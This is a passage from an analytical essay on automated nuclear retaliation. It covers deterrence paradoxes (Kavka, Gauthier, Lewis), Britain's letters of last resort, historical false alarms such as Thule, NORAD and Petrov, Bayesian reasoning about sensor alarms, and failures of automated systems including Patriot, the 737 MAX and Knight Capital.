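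Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, worked out how strange this position is. He imagined a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack by its rival. It fears that a bluff would leak, so it has to mean the threat. It also recognises that if the attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might finish off the human race. The harm it threatens is about as large as the harm it wants to prevent, or smaller. Kavka derived three paradoxes from this:

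1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong to do.
2. A rational and morally good person cannot form that intention, although a vengeful one can.
3. It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself.

The first paradox contradicts the natural belief that intending a wrong act is itself wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used that belief to argue that nuclear deterrence is immoral. Kavka replied that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the intended act never happens.

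A sincere threat to retaliate can be worth making even if carrying it out would be worse than holding back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose peace has a value of 1, an attack without retaliation 0.2, and an attack followed by retaliation 0. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 30 percent without the threat and 5 percent with it. Without the threat, the nation's expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. With the threat, and with retaliation certain to follow an attack, it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so the nation does better by making the threat. Once an attack has happened, however, the nation does better by holding back, which has a value of 0.2, than by retaliating, which has a value of 0.

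More generally, let *p* be the chance of an attack without the threat, *q* the chance with it, and *u* the value of an attack without retaliation. Making the threat gives a better expected outcome whenever *q* < *p*(1 − *u*). Once an attack has happened, retaliating is worse than not retaliating as long as *u* is above 0.

The second paradox follows because rational people can't seriously plan to do what they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do. Making a determined pledge isn't enough. To form the intention, a good leader would have to change his own values, perhaps through some kind of re-education, until he preferred retribution to the lives of innocent people. Kavka accepted that bluffing would usually be easier, so there may be few real cases. But he pointed out that strategists often insisted that nuclear deterrence needs a genuine intention to retaliate.

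Kavka mentioned that a defender can also make the threat believable by handing control to people known to be eager to punish, or to machines that retaliate automatically. A leader can install such a machine without corrupting himself by becoming vengeful. He may have a strong desire not to retaliate and no desire to do so, but accept some risk that it will happen. If the attack comes and the machine fires, it has followed his order exactly, even though he may have wanted only the threat.

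### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the threat

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka about the last step, arguing in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that carrying out the threat can be rational even after it has failed to deter. As MacIntosh summarises the reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), forming an intention is rational if it best serves the agent's aims, and if the intention is rational, so is acting on it. By this reasoning, the nation in the example should retaliate and accept 0 instead of 0.2, because the act belongs to a policy that was worth adopting.

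If this is right, the case for automating retaliation is much stronger. A leader who was rational both when signing the order and after the attack would have no reason to change their mind, and a machine that fired would be doing what the leader ought to want at both times.

A friendlier case, which Gauthier (1994) adapted from David Hume in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the idea behind the argument. Two farmers would each gain by helping with the other's harvest. One farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by returning the favour. If he always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help. His neighbour will see this, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier thought something must be wrong with an account of rationality that leaves its followers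 worse off by their own standards. He argued that the farmer has a reason to help because helping is part of the best overall course of action he could have chosen.

Several philosophers have denied that an act is rational just because it was useful to intend it. Parfit (2001) granted that the argument may seem plausible when it is about being trustworthy, but denied that an act becomes rational because it comes from a disposition that is in our interests. David Lewis (1984) had made a similar objection to the nuclear version in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. Gauthier had claimed that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy "cannot consistently reject the actions" it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different actions, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second.

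Lewis offered a limited defence of Gauthier's view. He argued that to form a real intention, a person has to give himself a desire that will lead to the act. Acting on that desire would then be rational, but only minimally, because it would clash with everything else he wanted. Even this defence doesn't apply to a machine, because the leader installs a rule and keeps his own desires, so after an attack the launch may not satisfy any desire of his.

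Gauthier's own later view is probably the most damaging to the 1984 argument. As MacIntosh describes it in a later paper on assurances and threats, the revised test is that acting on an intention is never rational if the agent expects to end up worse off than if he had never formed it. This test supports keeping promises but not carrying out failed threats. The retiring farmer who keeps his promise has to spend a day in his neighbour's fields, but he is still better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. A nation that retaliates after its threat has failed gets a payoff of 0, and it would have done better never to have made the threat, even if the attack had come anyway.

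Although Gauthier argued for sticking to commitments, he accepted in a footnote to the 1994 paper that a person may reasonably go back on an assurance if the situation turns out not to be what they thought it was, or differs significantly from what they had reason to expect. The accident, the terrorist bomb and the unheard ceasefire all fit that description.

### What a commander would know

Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual American deterrence, because no commander could ever know that vengeance was all that was left to achieve. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but little about how much of the country was left or whether the enemy had fired everything it had. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining weapons or help to stop the war. It might also provoke another attack, and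 it would kill vast numbers of people who had no say in the first attack.

Lewis concluded that American commanders should intend to counterattack only if, and only as far as, it would be right at the time. He was confident that this intention would deter any enemy, because even a strike limited to the enemy's unfired nuclear weapons would do terrible damage, and the enemy couldn't be sure that the Americans would stop there. His claim is more plausible for an arsenal as large as America's than for a small one that might not survive a first strike. Lewis treated it as a factual premise, and a government that rejected it would have more reason to commit itself to retaliation in advance.

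His argument partly supports the case for a Dead Hand. If retaliation might still protect what is left of the country, whoever ordered it might well want it even after deterrence has failed. But on this account, they want a counterattack only if it would do some good, and only of a kind that would. "Explosions and silence" is a very poor test of that. The system could detect the same explosions and silence whether the enemy had used its whole arsenal or a tenth of it.

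Lewis also warned readers not to "infer our intentions from our plans". American war plans included "massive attack options" that he hoped and believed nobody meant to use. Planners deliberately produce too many options, and a president can decline to use the worst of them. But once staff have matched an option to a scenario in an automatic system and the president has switched the system on, it will carry out that option in that scenario, whether he chose it because he wanted it used or because it looked frightening.

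Lewis thought missile crews would be right to fire when ordered, because the order would come from someone who shared their aims and probably knew somewhat more than they did. That reason is weaker for an order from an automatic system, which would result from a choice someone made before the attack, knowing nothing about it.

### Whose intention counts

The leader who signed the order has some claim to the final decision. He had the legal authority and, if Lowther and McGiffin's peacetime conference works as they hope, plenty of time and advice. People also bind themselves in advance because they expect to judge badly later, and a president who has just lost his capital may be unable to judge well.

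After an attack, the leader would know things he could only guess at when he signed the order, including whether there had been an attack at all. In the accident, terrorist, third-state and ceasefire cases, his later view would presumably match his earlier one, because he never wanted a launch in those situations. The two views differ over a full attack, where his main reason for the order no longer applies. He wanted to deter the attack by making the enemy expect retaliation, and a launch can no longer prevent it. Unless a strike would still achieve something else, his later view seems the better guide to what the operators want. If he is dead, someone has to work out what he would have wanted, and a fixed protocol has no step for that.

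Britain's letters of last resort are real instructions for use after a nuclear attack. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* describes them as identical handwritten notes, one for each of the four Vanguard-class submarines, each kept in a safe inside another safe. The British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, in *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), calls them arguably far less important than people assume.

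The public knows very little about what prime ministers write in their letters to nuclear submarine captains. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence, when asked for documents on the options open to a prime minister, answered in July 2026 that it held none and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters. Nobody keeps the old letters once new ones replace them. The usual list of options comes from a 2016 *Guardian* report, which gave only what they "are said to include": retaliate, go to Australia, join the command of the United States "if it is still there", or "use your own judgment".

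Because an enemy can't read the letter, a prime minister gains no deterrence by writing "retaliate" and loses none by writing something else, as long as nothing leaks. The enemy is deterred by the submarines and by not knowing what their captains will do. Prime ministers are therefore unusually free to write down what they would want after deterrence had failed. Someone designing a publicly announced Dead Hand has to consider how its rule looks to the enemy. They could announce one rule and secretly install another, but Kavka's nation feared that this kind of bluff would leak.

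The letters don't entirely settle whose intention counts. In the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, the sixth in ten years. A submarine on patrol during such a change presumably keeps the old letter until someone can replace it, so its captain might open instructions from a former prime minister. Any stored protocol has this problem unless each new leader reviews it promptly.

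If the reported options are accurate, two of them leave the decision to someone alive after the attack, either an American commander or the captain himself. Even a captain ordered to retaliate would have to judge whether Britain's government was gone and, unless the letter named a target, find out who had destroyed it. A prime minister could order a rule-based system to retaliate, but the system couldn't carry out an order to use its own judgment.

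## What does a fixed protocol do when its inputs are wrong?

A retaliation order can lead to a strike nobody wanted even when every sensor is correct, and sensors are sometimes wrong. A fixed protocol responds only to its inputs, so a false report of an explosion has the same effect as a true one unless another input in the rule contradicts it.

### Perimeter with false inputs

Perimeter's published conditions form a short rule that is easy to test on paper. If the officers in its bunker launch whenever the conditions hold, without using their own judgment, each condition depends on an assumption about what the equipment's readings mean.

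| Condition | What the equipment registers | What the designers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership has activated the system | A stored message | The danger behind the message still exists, or the leaders would have cancelled it |
| Nuclear weapons have exploded on home soil | Shaking ground, a jump in air pressure, radiation | Only a nuclear weapon causes these readings, and an enemy sent it |
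| The leadership is gone | No signal from the General Staff during the waiting period | Silence means that the leaders are dead or unable to command |

If the leaders activate the system in a crisis and the sensors then report an explosion that never happened, the equipment checks the links to the General Staff, finds them working, and stops the sequence. If the sensors correctly report no explosion but every link appears to be down, the system can't launch either. The main strength of a rule that requires every condition to be met is that one correct input is enough to block a launch.

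If both faults occur together, all the conditions are met and the missiles launch, even though the leaders are alive in their offices and their telephones have simply stopped working.

Two unrelated faults that each occur on one day in 1,000 will occur on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But a single event can cause both. A strong earthquake can shake the seismic sensors and cut the cables to the capital. A software error could also cause both faults if one computer handles the sensor data and the status of the links. Requiring a radiation reading as well would guard against the earthquake, but not the software error. Published accounts don't establish how Perimeter combines its sensors.

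The first condition, that leaders activate Perimeter, is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Leaders can activate the system in response to an uncertain warning, so a false alarm is one of the more likely reasons they would do so. Once it is active, a single fault could satisfy both remaining conditions.

### Five false alarms

The best-known false inputs in nuclear history were reports of incoming missiles, not of explosions. An early one came from the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, records that the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. The site reached its initial operating capability on 1 October 1960. Four days later, it signalled with 99.9 percent certainty to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses such warnings,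 that a massive Soviet attack was under way, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015).

The radar had picked up the moon. Its search antennas had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles and the moon is more than 80 times as far away, so whoever wrote the requirement presumably hadn't considered echoes from it. The 99.9 percent figure, whatever it measured, can't have allowed for them. The Air Force had cut back the first phase to save money, so a tracking radar that would have helped weed out false alarms was not finished until the following July.

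Officers soon realised that the warning was false. According to a popular account, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a senior officer named Slemon called off the alert because Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, and the Soviet Union would hardly launch a massive strike on its own leader. This is not a strong source, but if the story is right, the decision depended on Khrushchev's location, which no radar could have supplied.

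On 9 November 1979, test software on NORAD's computers was simulating a Soviet attack when the simulation was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. Screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the false transmission lasted three minutes, and it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that there was no attack. The main clue was that the satellites did not confirm any launches.

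Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how convincing the display was. Screens at several command centres simultaneously showed an all-out attack on command posts, bombers and missiles. Somebody had written the data to look like a real attack, and the screens agreed because they were all receiving it from NORAD. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the remedy, a separate test centre that cost $16 million.

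The false alarms of June 1980 are the best documented. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) attributed the alarms to a faulty chip that randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages.

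Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June:

- **02:25** The screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the headquarters for bombers and land-based missiles, shows two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200.
- **02:27** SAC sends its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **02:28** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. SAC's screen clears and the crews shut down their engines.
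- **02:31** SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- **02:39** The duty officer at the Pentagon, whose own screen has begun to show 200 missiles, calls a conference.
- **02:49** He upgrades it to a conference with more senior commanders.
- **02:51** An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific.
- **02:58** SAC ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first reading.

Within minutes, officers had reason to disbelieve the screens, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for why the alert went on so long after that.

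One part of the American response did follow a fixed rule, and the false data triggered it twice. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack, and he did so on 3 June. Three days later, NORAD was running its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the error. The error recurred, and SAC sent the crews to their aircraft again. Hart and Goldwater called the step prudent, and it was easy to reverse, but nobody could have reversed a launch if the rule had prescribed one.

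The two senators also concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The chip may not be the whole explanation. On 28 May a screen had briefly shown 9,000 missiles, a number that replacing zeros with twos cannot produce. Defense Secretary Harold Brown also told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

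Even basic facts about these alarms are uncertain. In one story, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 and then 2,200 missiles were on the way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive collection places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

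### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, as Physics Today recounts. According to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*, his instructions required him to report the detection to his superiors immediately as a confirmed attack, but he told them that the alarm was false.

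According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), Petrov doubted the warning because the United States seemed unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. The computer had in fact classified sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Real missiles would have landed within about half an hour, so any remaining doubt would have been resolved by then. His superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

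Popular accounts often add that Petrov saved the world, because a report of a confirmed attack would have led straight to a Soviet launch. Blair came close to this view. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, "would make a decision to retaliate".

Podvig doubts it for several reasons. The computer's alarm went up the chain of command automatically, whatever Petrov said. At least three higher command centres would then have assessed it: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions. This last point depends on Podvig's view, which Khromov's notes support, that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. Podvig still thinks Petrov made the right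 call under stress, since nobody, including Petrov, could be sure what a confirmation would have led to. If Petrov's instructions were as popular accounts describe, a machine that followed them would have confirmed the attack.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile, with an altitude and range close to those of an American Trident. The scientists had notified Russia in advance, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crew.

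Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts of the incident. According to several of them, the Russians realized within minutes that the rocket was no threat because it was heading away from Russia, while a Russian newspaper reported that the crisis lasted about half an hour. According to the Nuclear Museum, satellites watching the American missile fields probably also helped the Russians judge the rocket harmless, because they showed no wider attack. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig thinks the alarm is unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

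These five cases count against some kinds of automation more than others. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does in the published accounts, would not have launched in any of them. A system that launched on warning would have received these same inputs. Its designers could tell it to ignore small attacks, which would have worked in 1983 and 1995 but not in 1979 or 1980, when the false warnings were of 1,400 and 2,020 missiles. They could connect it directly to the sensors instead of to NORAD's processed display, which would have prevented the 1979 and 1980 errors but not the one at Thule, where the false signal came from the radar itself.

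### How much an alarm proves

An excellent warning system can produce alarms that are nearly all false, because attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

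0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent. Over 100,000 days, which is about 274 years, this system would give about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

The American record for 1979 and the first half of 1980 looks worse than this. In those 18 months, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, roughly one every four days, as well as 3,703 routine conferences. Four alarms, none of them an attack, went on to a conference with senior commanders.

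The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before it. If the daily chance of attack in a severe crisis is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same sensor is about 50 percent likely to be real. Slemon in effect made the opposite adjustment when he took into account where Khrushchev was. Designers can give a rule different settings for peace and crisis, but someone still has to choose the settings in advance and decide which one applies.

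How likely a real attack must be before a system should launch depends on how bad a mistaken launch would be compared with failing to retaliate against a real attack. If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad, launching has the better expected result only when the chance of a real attack is above 10/11, or about 90.9 percent, and a single alarm on an ordinary day leaves the chance far below that.

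### What a second sensor adds

The American practice of checking satellites against radars, which Hart and Goldwater call "dual phenomenology", works well against errors that only one kind of sensor makes. Sunlight on clouds may trigger a false alarm from an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo.

Suppose a second sensor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. Both will detect a real attack 98 percent of the time, and both will give a false alarm on the same day once in a million days. If both sound the alarm, the chance of an attack rises from about 1 percent to 90.7 percent, just short of the 90.9 percent needed in the example.

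Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that sets off both sensors at once. A false double alarm then occurs about once in 10,000 days instead of once in a million, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 9 percent. If the same cause affects every added sensor, even a hundred sensors in agreement could not raise that chance above about 9 percent, because they would still all give a false alarm together once in 10,000 days.

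In 1979 several command centres received the same false warning of an attack because NORAD's computer sent it to all of them. Officers could check the warning against the satellites and radars, which were independent of that computer. In June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but they received data from the big northern radars only through NORAD. A second sensor is much less useful if its data pass through the same computer as the first one's.

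Lowther and McGiffin's requirement that several algorithms agree has the same weakness. If they all read the same false data, their agreement is no more informative than four screens showing the same exercise.

Real events with innocent explanations are harder to guard against. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands for troop training. The possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House note published by the National Security Archive, and the conference ended five minutes later, after the missiles landed in Kamchatka. An infrared satellite and a radar could both have correctly detected that launch or the Norwegian rocket. GAO considered the 1979 and June 1980 failures preventable but expected that misleading launch reports could recur, "because no system can be built to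 cover all exceptions."

In the autumn of 1979, William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to a recent addition to the US war plan, an option to launch missiles under attack. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. He also pointed out that the counterstrike would hit empty Soviet silos.

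### The attack that the rule misses

A rule can also miss a real attack. Warning satellites compare what they detect with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet launches, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. If the operators make the system less sensitive, it produces fewer false alarms but may miss a launch. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

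The table applies the numbers from the illustration to several rules. In the last column, a tenth of false alarms occur in all the sensors at once.

| An alarm counts if it comes from | Real attacks missed | Average time between false alarms, independent sensors | The same, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
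| Both of two | 2% | 2,700 years | 27 years |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 900 years | 27 years |
| All three | 3% | 2.7 million years | 27 years |

With two sensors, requiring both to report an attack, rather than either one, makes false alarms much rarer but raises the share of missed attacks from 0.01 to 2 percent. Requiring any two of three produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than a single sensor, because the extra sensors supply more evidence. With three sensors, tightening the rule from two to all three misses about a hundred times as many attacks, and it prevents almost no false alarms if those have shared causes. The figures for missed attacks are optimistic because they assume the sensors fail independently, while an attacker would try to disable several at once.

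After June 1980, SAC changed its own rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare the data from NORAD with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. That would have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 June, but in a real attack the comparison would use up some of the few minutes they had to get away. Hart and Goldwater also worried that the controllers, who had handled the false data well, might not have been able to deal with a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy could try to cause that confusion deliberately.

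Perimeter's conditions also leave gaps. A surprise attack might come while the system is dormant. An enemy might kill the leaders with conventional weapons, leaving no nuclear explosion to detect. Automatic equipment might keep a link to the General Staff open after everyone there is dead. Each gap has an obvious remedy that makes a mistaken launch easier. If the operators keep the system active all the time, for example, an accident in peacetime could satisfy the remaining conditions.

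An enemy who knows about an exception can also plan around it. A rule to ignore very small attacks would have excluded Petrov's false alarm. But the Norwegian rocket worried some Russians because it was alone. They had considered that the United States might open an attack by exploding a single missile at high altitude to blind their radars to the missiles that followed.

Better inputs could reduce both errors, and improving them is the most promising use of AI in warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to identify false missile tracks from an object's speed, shape and altitude. It also discusses using AI to detect unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment, which might have helped in 1980. But software that learns from past launches could also mistake a real missile for a false track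 if it flies in an unfamiliar way.

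## How have automated systems obeyed their instructions and defeated their purpose?

A machine can follow its rule and still produce a result nobody wanted because its inputs are false. Norbert Wiener worried about a more general reason, that the machine might have been given the wrong purpose. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that anyone who uses a machine too fast for people to step in once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Arthur Samuel's remark that machines have no will came from a reply to this article.

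Wiener took some of his examples from stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner can switch the factory off at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles.

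Wiener applied this to nuclear war, where he thought learning machines might well be used to program "the pushing of the button" and simpler automatic devices were probably already in use. Like Horowitz decades later, he saw that programmers would have to use war games because they could not rely on experience of real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points while sacrificing the country.

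These were stories and a prediction. Official investigators have since documented real cases, four of which are especially well known. None involved nuclear weapons, and all the software was rule-based, unlike the learning machines Wiener mainly had in mind.

### The clock at Dhahran

The computer in a Patriot air-defence battery had an instruction to predict where a target would appear next and to look only there. After the radar first detected an object, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a small region of sky, called the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. If the object appeared inside the range gate, the software confirmed the target and the battery could fire. The purpose was to pick out real threats and shoot them down before they hit anything.

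GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that Patriot's designers built it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected each battery to move after a few hours to avoid detection. They had not planned for the conditions of the 1991 Gulf War, when the batteries stayed in fixed positions, some running for days without a restart, and faced Iraqi Scud missiles flying at about 3,750 miles per hour.

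The computer counted time in tenths of a second and then converted the count into a number with a precision of 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about one ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. The loss grew for as long as the computer stayed on:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error, in seconds | Shift of the range gate, in metres |
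|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, a Patriot missile battery's computer would look for an incoming Scud in the wrong place. On 25 February 1991, the battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. Because of this error, it did not fire at an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

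The same error would hardly have mattered in the war the designers expected. After four hours, it would have shifted the gate by about nine metres for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour.

### The Patriots of 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews had orders to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The orders were meant to protect the batteries from Iraqi missiles without hitting allied aircraft. The software recognised these missiles by their flight path and by their failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" query, which allied aircraft answer automatically.

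The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first failure. A Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Its friend-or-foe equipment had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and no warning light alerted the crew. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's.

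The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see what was happening in the wider airspace. They fired at the Tornado and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the result to Parliament, said the battery misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules". American investigators also concluded the crew had acted within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

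It is debatable how much of this the machine caused. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss, although other systems might have prevented it. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including crew training and air route planning. The protocol included people, but they had learned to react quickly and trust the system, so they added little to the software's output.

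After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

In early April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on military software accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become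 ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that military investigators blamed operators at two batteries and a command centre for mistaking the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew an F/A-18 was there. On Hawley's account, the officer's five-word order had an effect on the equipment that the officer did not intend.

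The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 allied flights in 30 days and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot's largely automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks, but most of the aircraft overhead were friendly. All nine missile engagements succeeded or probably did, and none of those missiles caused any damage.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

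Boeing gave the 737 MAX bigger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Flight-control software called MCAS was meant to correct this and make the new aircraft handle like the old ones. Its instruction was to move the tail surface to push the nose down if a sensor showed too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps up.

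The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The 2019 final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee describes how this led to the loss of Lion Air flight 610. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down while the aircraft was climbing normally out of Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after each correction. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

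On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also failed shortly after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crash killed 157 people. In both accidents, the software followed its specification for an aircraft with its nose too high. Boeing had relied on pilots as a safeguard, assuming they would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

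Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. Its software had instructions to split each customer's order into smaller ones, send those to the market and stop once it had bought or sold the full amount. The purpose was to make the trades customers had asked for.

According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight Capital had written new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code reused an order marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

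When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August 2012, marked orders reaching the eighth server started Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, so Power Peg kept trading after orders were filled. Staff tried to stop it by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, but those servers then started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The firm lost over $460 million, needed a rescue from investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

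### Three kinds of failure

These cases differ in where the instruction and its purpose came apart.

| Kind of failure | Clearest case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was wrong | The Tornado | The criteria for an enemy missile also fitted a friendly aircraft coming in to land |
| The rule assumed something false about its inputs | The 737 MAX | The software treated one sensor's reading as the true angle of the wing |
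| The code did not implement the rule | Knight Capital | One server ran an old function in place of the current one |

The F/A-18 shootdown mainly resembles the 737 MAX crashes, since the Patriot software treated a ghost track as a real missile. The Tornado shootdown partly resembles both, because the criteria assumed that an aircraft that didn't reply was not a friend. The Dhahran failure is harder to classify. The code did not calculate the time that the rule required, but it was accurate enough as long as batteries ran for only a few hours. The coding error caused harm because people were no longer using the system as assumed.

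Only the cases in which code failed contradict the claim that machines follow protocol. Knight's written rule was to stop when an order was complete, and the software didn't stop. The eighth server followed protocol only in the weakest sense, by executing the code it had.

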